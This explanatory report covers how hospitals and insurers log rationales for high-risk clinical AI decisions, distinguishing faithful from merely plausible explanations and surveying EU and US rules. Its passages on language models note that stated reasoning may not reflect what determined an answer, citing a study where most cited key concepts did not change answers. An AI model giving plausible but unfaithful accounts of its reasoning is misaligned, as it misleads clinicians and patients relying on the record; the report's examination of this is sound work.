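# Explaining high-risk clinical AI decisions: logged rationales, explainability coverage and faithfulness

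## What it means to explain and log a clinical AI decision

A clinical AI decision is an act or recommendation about one patient or insurance claim in which an AI system's output played a part, whether or not a person made the final choice. Its rationale is the stated reasons for that output. A hospital logs the rationale when it stores those reasons at the time of the decision and links them to the model version, the inputs, the output and the person involved. Hospitals, insurers and regulators increasingly want such a record for high-risk decisions. A decision is high-risk if a law or an organisation's own written rule classes it as one where an error could cause serious harm or loss of care. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care and proposed a logging protocol called MedLog.

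Suppose a doctor gets an alert on their phone that a patient on a general medical ward is at high risk of deteriorating, meaning an acute worsening that raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. The doctor examines the patient and asks the intensive care team for a review. Eight months later, the patient's family asks why the alert fired. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate in this way, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025). Stanford Hospital in California introduced an alert of this kind in 2021, and the published accounts of it show that the family's question has three different answers.

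### Three answers to one question

One way to explain an alert is to report what the model computed. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a logistic regression, a formula that weights each measurement, adds up the results and turns the total into a risk. It runs every 15 minutes for every inpatient, using the latest values of 31 physiological measures, and produces a score from 0 to 100. An alert fires when the score passes 65. On this account, an alert fired at 14:15 because, for example, the patient's 31 values and the model's weights gave a score of 68.

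The doctor saw almost none of that. The Stanford team deliberately hid the number because their model ranked patients only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect), and they did not want anyone to read a 75 as worse than a 68. The doctor instead saw a flag and a statement that flagged patients have a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. This figure describes flagged patients as a group. A banner on the chart explained what "high risk" meant, how accurate the model was and what to do next, but Holdsworth and colleagues mention no reason specific to the patient.

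The log must also record the clinician's reason, which is the human user's own ground for accepting, changing or rejecting the AI output. The Stanford workflow asked the clinician to judge whether the alert was relevant, then hold a short huddle with the team, agree on the likely reason for the deterioration and document the plan. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, note that the alert did not oblige anyone to take any specific action, so a record of the alert doesn't explain what the doctor did. The clinician's reason needs a separate entry because it can differ from the explanation of the score even when both are correct. For example, a doctor might write "probable aspiration pneumonia" about a patient whose score had gone up mainly because of heart rate.

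MedLog has separate fields for internal artifacts (such as attributions and reasoning traces), what the patient or clinician was meant to see, clinical actions, and user feedback. The field for internal artifacts is optional, so a hospital can fully comply with the protocol and still be unable to tell a patient's family what the model computed.

That gap can matter a good deal. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to follow BEACON, an alert for circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit at Bern's university hospital. Among patients who did deteriorate within the following eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. The score fell even though the patients were not getting better, because the model was partly using how recently someone had ordered a test as a stand-in for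 how worried the staff were. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for recovery.

### Three kinds of system and their usual explanations

The Stanford and Bern alerts are both risk scores that a program computes from patient records. The usual explanation for a risk score is a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the output. A doctor might see that a breathing rate of 28 added 14 points, low oxygen added 9 and a normal temperature took off 2. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that the most common method for data in tables is SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (2026) cautions that a SHAP value measures an input's contribution to the prediction and does not show that the input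 caused the outcome. It adds that credit can shift between two strongly correlated inputs.

Different methods can attribute the same prediction to different factors. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses a correct prediction of deterioration and the top three factors from each of two methods. The lists differed, and only one contained the vital sign that set off the alarm. Either list, logged alone, would have looked fine to a reviewer.

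A program that reads medical images, such as one that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, usually comes with a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions that are supposed to have influenced its output. The map shows where those regions are but not what the model responded to in them. A warm patch low in the left lung could mean the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a tube already in place.

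A language model that advises on clinical decisions, such as whether to refer a patient as an emergency, produces stated reasoning, which is text giving reasons for its answer. This text may come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it. Clinicians will probably find stated reasoning the easiest of these explanations to read because it resembles a colleague's note. But the way a language model generates text does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that determined its answer.

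### The model in general and the decision in particular

Much of what is called explanation concerns a model as a whole. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, from the UK's medicines regulator (MHRA), separates global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour across all its predictions, from local ones, which cover a single case. It is an account of a March 2025 workshop, not formal policy. Workshop participants thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more useful to clinicians. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), similarly separates process-based explanations of how a system works from outcome-based explanations of one decision. Model cards, the short documents in which developers set out a model's design, test results and known limits, explain the model as a whole.

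*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, counted 64 studies that reported some method of explanation and found that most of them gave a general ranking of features instead of explaining one patient's result. Such a ranking can be correct and still mislead about an individual, so only an explanation of the single output counts as a rationale. For example, lactate may be the most important input across ten thousand patients but have had no effect on the result for one of them.

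A person can read some models directly, while others need a separate explanation afterwards. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes Q-ADDS, a points score that two Brisbane hospitals use. Q-ADDS converts vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature into a score from 0 to 8 or more, and a nurse with the chart could check the result. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) describes a similar tool, NEWS2, which experts built from clinical experience and which is widely used across England. By contrast, eCARTv5, a commercial ward score, is a gradient boosted machine, according to the regulatory summary reproduced on the site of Innolitics, a medical software firm. This type of model typically combines a large number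 of small decision trees, so nobody checks its results by hand. The Stanford formula is closer to the models a person can read directly, provided the hospital has the weights.

A rationale for one alert has to identify correctly what moved that output, which can be tested, but it does not have to reproduce the whole model. Hackstadt argues in *Beyond Explainability*, a March 2026 essay for an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, that an explanation added afterwards can only approximate a complex model, because one that matched it completely would be the model. On this view, such explanations are fit for auditing a model but not for justifying a single prediction to a patient. The argument does not seem to establish that, because an approximation of the whole model can still be right about one prediction.

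The alternative is to choose readable models in the first place, but sources disagree about how much accuracy this sacrifices. Hackstadt holds that the loss in clinical settings is small or absent, and the MHRA document calls the supposed trade-off a myth. However, *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* cites studies in which machine-learning scores often beat rule-based ones like NEWS2, though they also raised many false alarms. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a points table that experts drew up by hand is not the best readable model anyone could build. A readable score can still dissatisfy doctors, who told Blythe and colleagues that Q-ADDS scores felt arbitrary and that they would rather have the probability of a specific event.

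### Faithfulness and plausibility

With a points score, the explanation is the same as the computation, but with any other model the two can differ. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction in this form comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Medical device researchers often write "fidelity" for faithfulness.

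*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. An image classifier has learned to tell sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the picture. A heat map that highlights this background looks wrong to a radiologist, who expected to see a tumour, but it correctly shows what the classifier relied on. It is especially useful to log because it reveals that the classifier is broken. If the heat map highlighted the tumour instead, the radiologist would accept it and the fault would go unnoticed.

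Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. A clinician's approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. In the interviews by Rahman and colleagues, clinicians favoured explanations that fitted their own picture of the patient, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". That is sensible when treating a patient, but it doesn't test whether the explanation reflects how the model made its prediction. Even a match between the explanation and the vital sign that set off the alarm doesn't establish this, because the tool in that study predicted alarms up to eight hours ahead and may have relied on a different sign from the one that eventually crossed the threshold.

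Faithfulness is hard to establish for complex models because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe their decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and do not always agree. Early results give some cause for concern. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six language models on medical exam questions. Only 23.3% of the concepts that the models had cited as key changed the answer when removed from the question. Some of the others may still have mattered, if another finding in the question pointed to the same diagnosis.

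### Coverage, and an invented hospital

The term "explainability coverage" has no settled definition, and Lago and colleagues write that even "explainability" lacks a precise one. The term could naturally mean the share of a hospital's decisions that have a logged rationale. But a catalogue of measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defines "coverage" as the fraction of inputs for which an explanation method gives a valid result. This is a property of the method, so a hospital could use a method with perfect coverage in this sense without logging any rationales.

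"Explainability coverage" tends to refer to any of three measures, each a share of all high-risk decisions. Presence coverage is the share with any logged rationale. Complete coverage is the share whose logged rationale has every required field filled with valid content. Faithful coverage is the estimated share whose rationale is both complete and faithful.

Each measure is stricter than the one before, so the figure can only fall or stay level from presence to completeness to faithfulness. Software can find an empty field, and a reviewer with a form can spot a missing reason, but measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that checklists "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". Faithful coverage is called "estimated" because the result for the whole log is inferred from the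 cases tested.

A hypothetical hospital uses three AI systems to make 10,000 high-risk decisions in one quarter.

| System at the invented hospital | High-risk decisions in the quarter | Explanation it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score that raises deterioration alerts | 6,000 | Feature attribution |
| Chest X-ray reader | 3,000 | Heat map |
| Language model advising on emergency referrals | 1,000 | Stated reasoning |

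The 6,000 are alerts rather than scores. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, most of which trigger no alert. In the Stanford evaluation by Gallo and colleagues, only 771 of 9,896 patients reached the threshold of 65. The invented figure is modest for a hospital. The smaller of the two Brisbane hospitals, with 175 beds, had about 42,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, or about 10,500 a quarter, although that count includes mild alerts that require only extra observations.

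## Deciding which decisions need a logged explanation

A hospital must decide what counts as one decision and which decisions are high-risk before it can report what share of its high-risk decisions has a logged rationale. Those two choices can change the figure more than any improvement to the log. EU and US rules don't fully settle them, because they mostly classify systems rather than individual decisions. None of the rules discussed here requires a hospital to store a model's reasons for every high-risk decision.

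### Listing the systems and defining one decision

The first step is to list every AI system whose output reaches a clinician, a patient or a claims handler. Purchasing records will miss some, such as prediction tools bundled with the electronic health record and general chatbots that staff use on their own. For each system, the list should give the version, the supplier's stated purpose and what staff actually use it for.

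An AI tool may be used for something other than its stated purpose, and this matters under EU law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that a tool's intended purpose determines its legal class, and that regulators look for that purpose in marketing and instructions as well as in technical documents. An organisation that changes the purpose may take on the developer's obligations. If several AI modules form one system, a single high-risk module can make the whole system high-risk.

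The next step is to define what counts as one decision for each system. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has 300 inpatients on an average day, its risk score runs every 15 minutes, and the software stores a rationale only for the first alert in each series of alerts about a patient.

| What counts as one decision | Total in a 90-day quarter | Share with a logged rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Every score the model computes | 2,592,000 | 0.1% |
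| Every alert a clinician receives | 6,000 | 42% |
| Every episode (a run of alerts about one patient with no gap over 12 hours) | 2,500 | 100% |

All three rows use the same log of 2,500 stored rationales. Counting every score makes little sense because nobody sees or acts on most of them. Counting episodes is easier to defend because a team that has just examined a patient and agreed on a plan doesn't make a fresh decision each time the same alert repeats. But a later alert can fire for a different reason. A fast heart rate may set off a patient's first alert and falling oxygen another six hours later, and the family will ask about the second one. The invented hospital therefore counts alerts, which gives a quarterly total of 6,000.

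An alert count depends on the software's settings. Many alert systems pause for some hours after firing, and lengthening that pause from two hours to eight would cut the number of "decisions" without changing care. The hospital should include this setting in its definition of a decision and note any change to it beside the quarterly figure.

Counting alerts also leaves out patients who never triggered one. These can be the worst cases, as with the Bern model whose predicted risk fell as laboratory results got older. The total excludes scores that nobody sees, because they aren't recommendations, but the hospital can still review every patient who deteriorated without an alert and report those cases separately. If staff can see the scores on a dashboard, the total includes any low score that a doctor relies on to leave a patient on the ward.

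The other two systems need different definitions. For the chest X-ray reader, one decision is one examination with a displayed result. Negative results count too, because a doctor who sees "no pneumonia" may send the patient home. For the language model, one decision is one piece of advice about one referral. Follow-up questions belong to the same decision unless the advice changes. An insurer would probably count each determination on a claim as one decision, and an appeal as a new one.

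### Grading the risk before counting

Three questions help determine which decisions need a logged explanation: how much harm an error could do, whether staff could undo it in time, and whether the person using the output could tell it was wrong.

Severity has to include how people respond to the model's output as well as the model's own errors. A false alarm from the deterioration alert might take up half an hour of a team's time, but if a doctor dismisses a true alert, the patient may die. Loss of care matters too, because an insurer that wrongly refuses rehabilitation can cause serious harm.

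Reversibility depends on how quickly someone finds an error. If a radiologist re-reads every X-ray within an hour, most wrong results will do little damage. If emergency doctors act on the AI result overnight and the radiologist reports the next morning, some patients will have gone home by then. The same software can therefore belong in different risk groups at different hospitals, or at different times of day.

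The last question is whether users have the time and information to check an output in practice. A nurse can add up the Q-ADDS points again from the chart, and a radiologist can look at the X-ray. A ward doctor can examine the patient but can't rework a score built from 31 measurements. Language-model advice is harder to classify, because a doctor can compare it with the notes but may not do so if the stated reasoning is fluent. A hospital should treat an output as checkable only if staff do check it.

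Device regulators have used a similar scheme for years. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed four categories for medical software. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software's information is used to treat or diagnose, to drive the next step in care, or only to inform it. The categories are useful for judging severity, but they don't grade how easily a particular clinician could spot an error.

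The invented hospital considers severity first rather than averaging scores for the three questions, because in an average, good marks for reversibility and checking could cancel out a risk of death. If an error could plausibly cause death, lasting injury or the loss of needed care, the decision is high-risk unless staff routinely check the output and correct errors before harm occurs. A decision is also high-risk if it comes from a system that the law classes as high-risk. All three of the hospital's systems meet the test. A tool that drafts appointment letters usually would not, but one that decides who gets an appointment might.

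The hospital should write down which decisions need a logged explanation before anyone measures coverage. The record should include the date, the name of the person who approved it and a reason for each system left out. Otherwise the hospital will be tempted to adjust the rule to the results. If the X-ray reader stored no heat maps and the other two systems always stored a rationale, coverage would be 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%. Reclassifying the 3,000 X-ray decisions as low-risk would remove them from the count and raise coverage to 100%. There may be a good clinical reason to reclassify them, but the change should apply from the next quarter, and the hospital should publish coverage under both rules once.

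### What the rules demand

People often confuse the different legal duties to explain. A rule may require a reason for a single decision, a general description of the model, or only a log of what happened.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it demands | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Developer and user organisation | A log of events | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
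| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Mainly the developer | A description of the system, and outputs that users can interpret | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | User organisation | A reason for one decision, on request, for Annex III systems only | 2 August 2026 on the text, though its present effect is unclear |
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation in control of the data | A reason for one automated decision, on request | 25 May 2018 |
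| US FDA test for decision support | Software maker | A basis the clinician can review for each recommendation, with no log | In law since December 2016 |
| US health-record certification rule | Maker of certified record software | A description of the model | 1 January 2025, with a later proposal to remove it |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | Insurer | A reason for each denial | In force |
| California insurance law | Insurer | A reason for each denial, which a clinician must decide | AI provisions since 1 January 2025 |

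### Logs and interpretable outputs under the EU AI Act

A medical AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, which include medical device law. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa and above, which excludes simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The invented hospital's risk score and X-ray reader would almost certainly qualify under Article 6(1) as medical devices.

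Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A medical system's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 by recording times, versions, inputs and outputs but no reasons.

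Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The family in the opening example asked about an alert after eight months. A hospital that kept its AI log only for the minimum period might have deleted the entry by then, although national rules on medical records will often require longer storage.

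Articles 13 and 14 come closer to requiring explanations. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe any technical features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't oblige every developer to build such features. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system interpret its output correctly, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. Neither article requires hospitals to save an explanation for each patient.

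The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, left the wording of these five articles alone but changed the dates they apply to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and complains that the EU mainly bought itself time. The unchanged duties are convenient for a hospital planning its log.

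The Act has a large exception for older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), it covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption extends to new units of the same model. The new logging duties would therefore not apply to an alert system that a private hospital installs in 2029 if the system first went on sale in 2027 and its design has not changed. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

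Medical devices stay within the high-risk regime. The amendment moved only one of the product laws in Annex I, the one on machinery, to the part where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. But a new Article 2(13) allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to product AI where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. They could cover the developer's duties on logs and interpretable outputs, but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep logs. According to Lölfing, a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main rulebook for medical AI.

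### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions made using high-risk AI. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page limits this right to systems "listed in Annex III", apart from critical infrastructure, so a patient has no right under Article 86 if the AI is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where a system is covered, the deployer must have made a decision based on its output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

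Annex III does include some healthcare uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. Point 5(d) covers emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that screens applications for healthcare to decide which need closer examination as high-risk, even if an official makes the final choice. They exempt a system that only summarises medical reports for an official who must read the relevant information anyway, because it performs a narrow preparatory task.

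Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes claims management from that entry. Article 86 would therefore apply when a private insurer uses AI to set a premium, but apparently not when it uses AI to check whether a claim is valid. A public body that uses AI to decide whether someone may receive care could still fall under point 5(a).

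Emergency triage is less clear, because many triage tools are also medical devices. The draft guidelines, which are non-binding, put triage tools that meet the medical device conditions under Article 6(1) and Annex I, and other triage tools under Annex III. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once to a tool that is a medical device. The wording gives some support to each view. One paragraph says such tools "shall also be classified" as products, which suggests a double classification, but then uses Annex III for cases where Article 6(1) does not apply. A patient's right to an explanation could depend on which view is correct. Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III without excluding those that are also medical devices, which seems to favour the patient.

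Article 86 could therefore apply to at most 1,000 of the invented hospital's 10,000 high-risk decisions, the ones where the language model advises on emergency referrals. The hospital's own rule has to cover the rest.

The amendment delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stayed in place, except for provisions with their own dates. As the Act is written, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since that date.

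Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A hospital could therefore argue that no system yet has the status that Article 86 requires. It could also rely on the exemption for older systems, since every system in use today reached the market before the cut-off. A patient could answer that Annex III already lists the relevant uses and that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86. The text doesn't resolve this. The amendment did delay Article 26, which requires that people be told when an Annex III system helped to make a decision about them, so for now many patients wouldn't know that they had anything to ask about.

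Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reads this as referring mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

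On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not be enough, but it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

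This is probably the most demanding EU rule on what an explanation must contain, because it concerns what was actually done with one person's data. For a triage tool, a suitable answer might be that the patient would have moved up the queue with an oxygen level of 91% instead of 95%. The hospital could give that answer months later only if it had kept the inputs and could still run the same model version.

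Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most clinical decisions because a doctor examines the patient and makes a real choice. But a doctor's nominal presence may not be enough to exclude a decision. In an earlier case on credit scores, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a triage score that staff almost never overrule might qualify, even if a nurse's name is on every entry. This argument does not apply to an alert that doctors often dismiss.

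### United States: three partial rules

The FDA's test determines whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, on several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA looks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm's logic and the evidence behind it, and for relevant facts about the patient, such as missing data.

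The test requires a description of the model and a reviewable basis for each recommendation, but it doesn't require anything to be stored. Software that fails the test is a device and has to meet the FDA's device requirements, but it doesn't have to explain itself better. Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption however well it explains its results, so the chest X-ray reader is a device. The deterioration alert probably is too, since the FDA has doubted that clinicians have time to review the basis of an urgent alarm. The test might matter most for the language model, because its maker has a commercial reason to show grounds that a doctor can review, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

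Since January 2025, the federal health-record rule has required makers of certified record software to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data, validation, fairness testing and maintenance. None of these items explains an individual patient's result, and the duty falls on the software maker, not the hospital. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital that relies on them should check the current certification rule and ask for the same information in its contracts.

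Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers that run Medicare benefits for many older Americans, must state specific reasons each time they refuse coverage. A physician or other suitable health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. In February 2024 the Medicare agency told plans that they may use an algorithm to help them decide but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, it said that a model's prediction of how long someone will need care after leaving hospital can't by itself justify ending that care. Since January 2026 plans have also had to give the requesting doctor or hospital a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for items and services other than drugs. The agency proposed further AI safeguards in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

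States have added their own limits. Since January 2025, California has barred AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may do so. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and regulators can inspect it. California insurance law already required a clear written explanation of a denial, including the clinical reasons. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such adverse decisions, wholly or partly.

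The reason in a denial letter, like a clinician's reason, needn't match the model's. A claims system might flag a request for rehabilitation because similar patients usually went home after 16 days, and the reviewing physician might then refuse it because the patient can climb stairs unaided. The letter could satisfy the rule by citing the patient's ability to climb stairs, but the record wouldn't show why the system flagged the request.

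## What an explanation should contain

The law mostly doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, so a hospital or insurer that wants both the system's reasons and the clinician's on record has to ask for both. One way to decide what to include is to list the questions that patients, doctors and investigators are likely to ask and give each question its own field in the record.

| Field | Question it answers |
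|---|---|
| Output and its uncertainty | What did the system conclude, and how often is it right at this level? |
| Inputs and their age | Which facts about the patient did it use, and how old were they? |
| Missing information | What did it lack, and what does it never take into account? |
| Factors that moved the output | Why did this patient get this result? |
| Guideline or evidence | What rule or research does the recommendation rest on? |
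| Known limits | How well does the system work for patients like this one? |
| What would have changed the output | How different would the patient have had to be? |
| Clinician's reason | Why did the doctor act on the output, or ignore it? |

A probability alone is not enough to answer the first question. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests telling patients what the system's confidence means in practical terms. A risk of 0.34 is easier to interpret if the record also includes how many patients with similar scores later deteriorated.

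The age of each input matters because a model may treat an old result as current or, like the Bern alert, respond to the age itself. The inputs also matter to patients because, as the ICO points out, someone who knows which data went into a decision can challenge it if a value was wrong or irrelevant. A patient can contest a blood result filed under the wrong name much more easily than a weight in a formula.

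Information can be missing in two ways. Sometimes nobody has measured one of the model's inputs, and the software fills in a typical value. In other cases the model has no input for something a doctor would consider. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of the second kind from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know that. A doctor could equally assume that a risk score allows for a patient's medicines when it doesn't.

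An explanation should record the factors that moved the output and the changes that would have altered it in separate fields, because the largest factor isn't always decisive. If a patient's risk is far above the alert threshold, the alert might still fire without the largest factor. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* makes a similar distinction between the main factors in a prediction and those that decisively affect the result.

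The guideline entry should include a version number, since guidelines change, and should read "none" if the system didn't use one. Known limits should be specific to patients like this one, because a warning that the model "may be inaccurate" applies to every patient. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, ask for the model's error rates or limits of reliability for patients with the same clinical presentation. Few hospitals will have those figures for narrow groups, so the entry may often have to state that nobody has checked the model's reliability for such patients.

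### A filled-in rationale for one alert

Suppose the invented hospital's risk score raises an alert at 14:15 for a 71-year-old on a general ward. The score estimates the probability of deterioration within 24 hours, and an alert fires at 0.25. This patient's risk is 0.34. The baseline is 0.05, the model's average prediction for a reference group of ward patients. A feature attribution divides the difference among the inputs:

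0.05 + 0.14 (lactate) + 0.09 (breathing rate) + 0.08 (blood pressure) + 0.02 (age) − 0.04 (everything else) = 0.34

The full rationale might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and its uncertainty | Risk of deterioration within 24 hours: 0.34. Last year 128 of 412 patients with scores between 0.30 and 0.40 deteriorated (31%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 36%). |
| Inputs and their age | Lactate 3.8 mmol/L, 4 hours 35 minutes old. Breathing rate 26 a minute and blood pressure 94/58, both 10 minutes old. Age 71. Link to the other 27 inputs. |
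| Missing information | No white-cell count in the past 24 hours, so the software used the ward average. The model has no input for medicines, nurses' concerns or the patient's wishes about intensive care. |
| Factors that moved the output | Baseline 0.05. Lactate +0.14, breathing rate +0.09, blood pressure +0.08, age +0.02, all other inputs −0.04. |
| Guideline or evidence | None used by the model. The alert threshold and the response come from the hospital's deterioration policy, version 4.1. |
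| Known limits | May understate risk in patients on beta-blockers, which slow the heart. This patient takes one. |
| What would have changed the output | With a lactate of 1.2 and everything else the same, the risk would have been 0.17 and no alert would have fired. |
| Clinician's reason | Accepted the alert. Crackles at the right lung base and a new need for oxygen suggest pneumonia with sepsis. Started antibiotics and asked for an intensive care review at 14:40. |

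The 0.17 has to come from rerunning the model with a different lactate value. Subtracting lactate's 0.14 from 0.34 would give 0.20, but subtraction can give the wrong answer when inputs interact. In this invented model, a high lactate raises the risk more in a patient who is also breathing fast, and the attribution assigns part of that joint effect to breathing rate.

The −0.04 for everything else could also hide larger contributions that offset each other, such as +0.08 for low oxygen and −0.12 for a normal temperature, and a doctor would want to know about the oxygen. The hospital should therefore store all 31 contributions, even if the screen shows only four. The contributions may be unfaithful even though they add up to 0.34, since many other sets of numbers would give the same total.

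Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, give a similar example for a sepsis alert. Their record contains the claim, the evidence, a confidence of 0.87, the conflicting signs, the screening rules and the version of the hospital's sepsis protocol. But it lists a raised heart rate, a high lactate and notes mentioning infection without showing how much each contributed to the alert. These findings could all be true of the patient without being the reason the model raised the alert. The example also omits the age of the inputs and what would have changed the result.

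The patient needs far less. The doctor might say:

"This afternoon, a computer program that checks whether patients are getting sicker flagged you, mainly because of this morning's blood test, your fast breathing and your low blood pressure. About three in ten patients with a result like yours become seriously ill within a day, so I examined you. I found signs of a chest infection and asked the intensive care team to see you."

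Unlike the full record, a rationale that reads "high risk based on multiple factors" explains nothing about a particular alert, because it is true of practically every alert the system raises. A quick test for an empty rationale is to paste it into another patient's record and see whether it is still true. "Abnormal vital signs and blood results" would still be true in most records, whereas a lactate of 3.8 from 09:40 would be wrong for almost any other patient. Software that only checks whether the field contains text would accept all three.

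### The ICO's six types of explanation

The ICO's guidance covers all kinds of AI-assisted decisions and describes six types of explanation. Some of these types belong mainly in a general document about the system, so a hospital shouldn't copy that material into every record.

| ICO type | What it covers | Where a hospital might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the result, in plain language | The record of the decision |
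| Data | The data behind the decision, and the data used to build the model | The record for the patient's data, the model's documents for the rest |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The hospital's AI policy, with a contact in the record |
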